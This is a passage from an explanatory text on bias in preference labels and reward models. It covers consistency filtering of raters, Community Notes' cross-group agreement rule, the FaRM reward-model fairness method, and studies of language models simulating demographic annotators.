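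Demographics, ideology and personality explained little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so filtering out inconsistent raters there would not mainly remove one group. Filtering likeness ratings this way might. Suppose raters judge the same pair twice, make independent mistakes each time, and are 90% accurate on their own group and 75% accurate on the other. They will repeat 82% of their answers on their own group and 62.5% on the other. If four in five portraits show people from group A, raters from A will repeat 78% of their answers overall and raters from B only 66%. A single cut-off would then remove mostly B's raters, who are the best judges of B's portraits. A separate cut-off for each target group would avoid this. No consistency check would catch a rater who misreads the same AAL sentence the same way every time.

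### Requiring agreement across groups

Another approach is to accept a judgment only if people who usually disagree both support it. X uses this approach for Community Notes, which are corrections that users write for other people's posts. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give its model of how rater $u$ will rate note $n$:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

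The average tendency to call notes helpful is $\mu$, the rater's generosity is $i_u$, and the note's helpfulness is $i_n$. The product $f_u f_n$ is large when the rater and the note lean the same way. The basic rule is to publish a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. In principle, this removes favouritism well, because support from one side alone counts as bias rather than helpfulness.

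In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm hid only 1.3% of helpful notes when every rater rated every note, but more than 40% in every condition where each rater saw a realistic fraction of the notes. When the notes were polarised, nearly 80% of those it published were unhelpful. Errors also rose when raters mostly rated notes from their own side, which the paper calls in-group bias. A developer can prevent this by assigning items to raters, but hostile raters are harder to guard against. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the algorithm published no helpful notes.

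For harm labels, requiring agreement can discard the knowledge that a diverse pool was meant to add. If Black raters recognise the stereotype in the lawyer story and other raters don't, the formula will treat the split as bias, and the story will pass as harmless. The method also can't correct a mistake that every group makes, because the groups will then agree.

### Repairing the reward model

Li and colleagues leave the labels alone and retrain the finished reward model. Their method, FaRM, uses the answers from their audit that imitate different groups, taking pairs that the reward model scored very differently. It minimises

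$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r_\theta(x,a_1) - r_\theta(x,a_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

The first part pushes the two answers' scores together. The second keeps the model's parameters $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Without the second part, giving every answer the same score would be a perfect solution.

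The table shows, for each reward model, the average gap in percentage points between the groups it agreed with most and least, and its scores on four kinds of standard test.

| Reward model | Average gap | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | 5.9 | 94.4 | 40.8 | 49.9 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2B, after FaRM | 3.4 | 88.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 5.5 | 91.6 | 84.9 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
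| Llama 3.2 3B, after FaRM | 3.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 87.5 | 86.1 |

The gaps shrank by more than 40%, but every test score fell, by as much as 11 points. The lower scores probably explain some of the narrowing, because a reward model that guessed at random would agree equally with everyone. They probably don't explain all of it, since the Llama model's lead over random guessing fell by only 12% to 32%, depending on the test. The researchers also chose the best value of $\lambda$ using their test data, which may make the results look better than they are.

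FaRM could correct a preference between equally good outputs, such as the 0.20 margin against AAL in the earlier example. It can't restore a margin that raters' poor perception has made too small, because it only brings scores closer together. It would also erase differences that should remain, because it teaches the reward model to score answers in two groups' voices equally even when one answer is less accurate or less helpful.

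### AI judges that imitate groups

A developer who lacks raters from some group might ask a language model to answer as a member would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 models this way on the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They scored how closely each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings matched the ratings that members of each group had given. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the model and the group are at opposite ends of the rating scale.

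Without any instruction about identity, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. The average gap between White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models, so the imbalance was already present after pretraining. The gap was smaller, at 0.047, for instruction-tuned models.

Instructing a model to answer as a member of a particular group tended to move its ratings towards those of majority groups but away from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, and naming two characteristics made it worse. It appeared in the instruction-tuned models, so Occhipinti and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible source. Each text had only about six ratings, so the human ratings in a comparison often come from very few people.

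One example shows how such a judge can erase disagreement within a group. Four women rated a comment about laws restricting women's choices. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When instructed to answer as a woman, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. The instruction brought the model's answer slightly closer to the women's ratings, but that answer implied that the women nearly all agreed.

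Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to test whether simulated annotators disagree as real ones do. The majority verdicts of real Black and White annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. For simulated Black and White annotators, kappa was 0.71 with Nemo, 0.51 with Llama 3.1 and 0.26 with Qwen 3. Simulated Christians and atheists agreed no better than chance with Llama 3.1, although the real groups had a kappa of 0.65. A developer who relied on Llama or Qwen would greatly overestimate how much these groups disagree.

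The study also examined whether judgments change when a post targets the annotator's own group. Llama 3.1 partly reproduced the human pattern, while the other two models did so weakly or inconsistently. Even a faithful imitation would help only with opinions, because telling a model to answer as an Asian rater gives it no new information about Asian faces.

Simulated ratings may be more useful alongside human ones. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan et al., 2026) combines imperfect simulated ratings with human ratings from an unrepresentative sample to estimate a system's quality. The estimate remains valid if either the model that predicts ratings or the one that reweights the sample is good enough. The method could show a developer how well a system serves a group with few raters, but it doesn't supply the individual preference labels needed to train a reward model.
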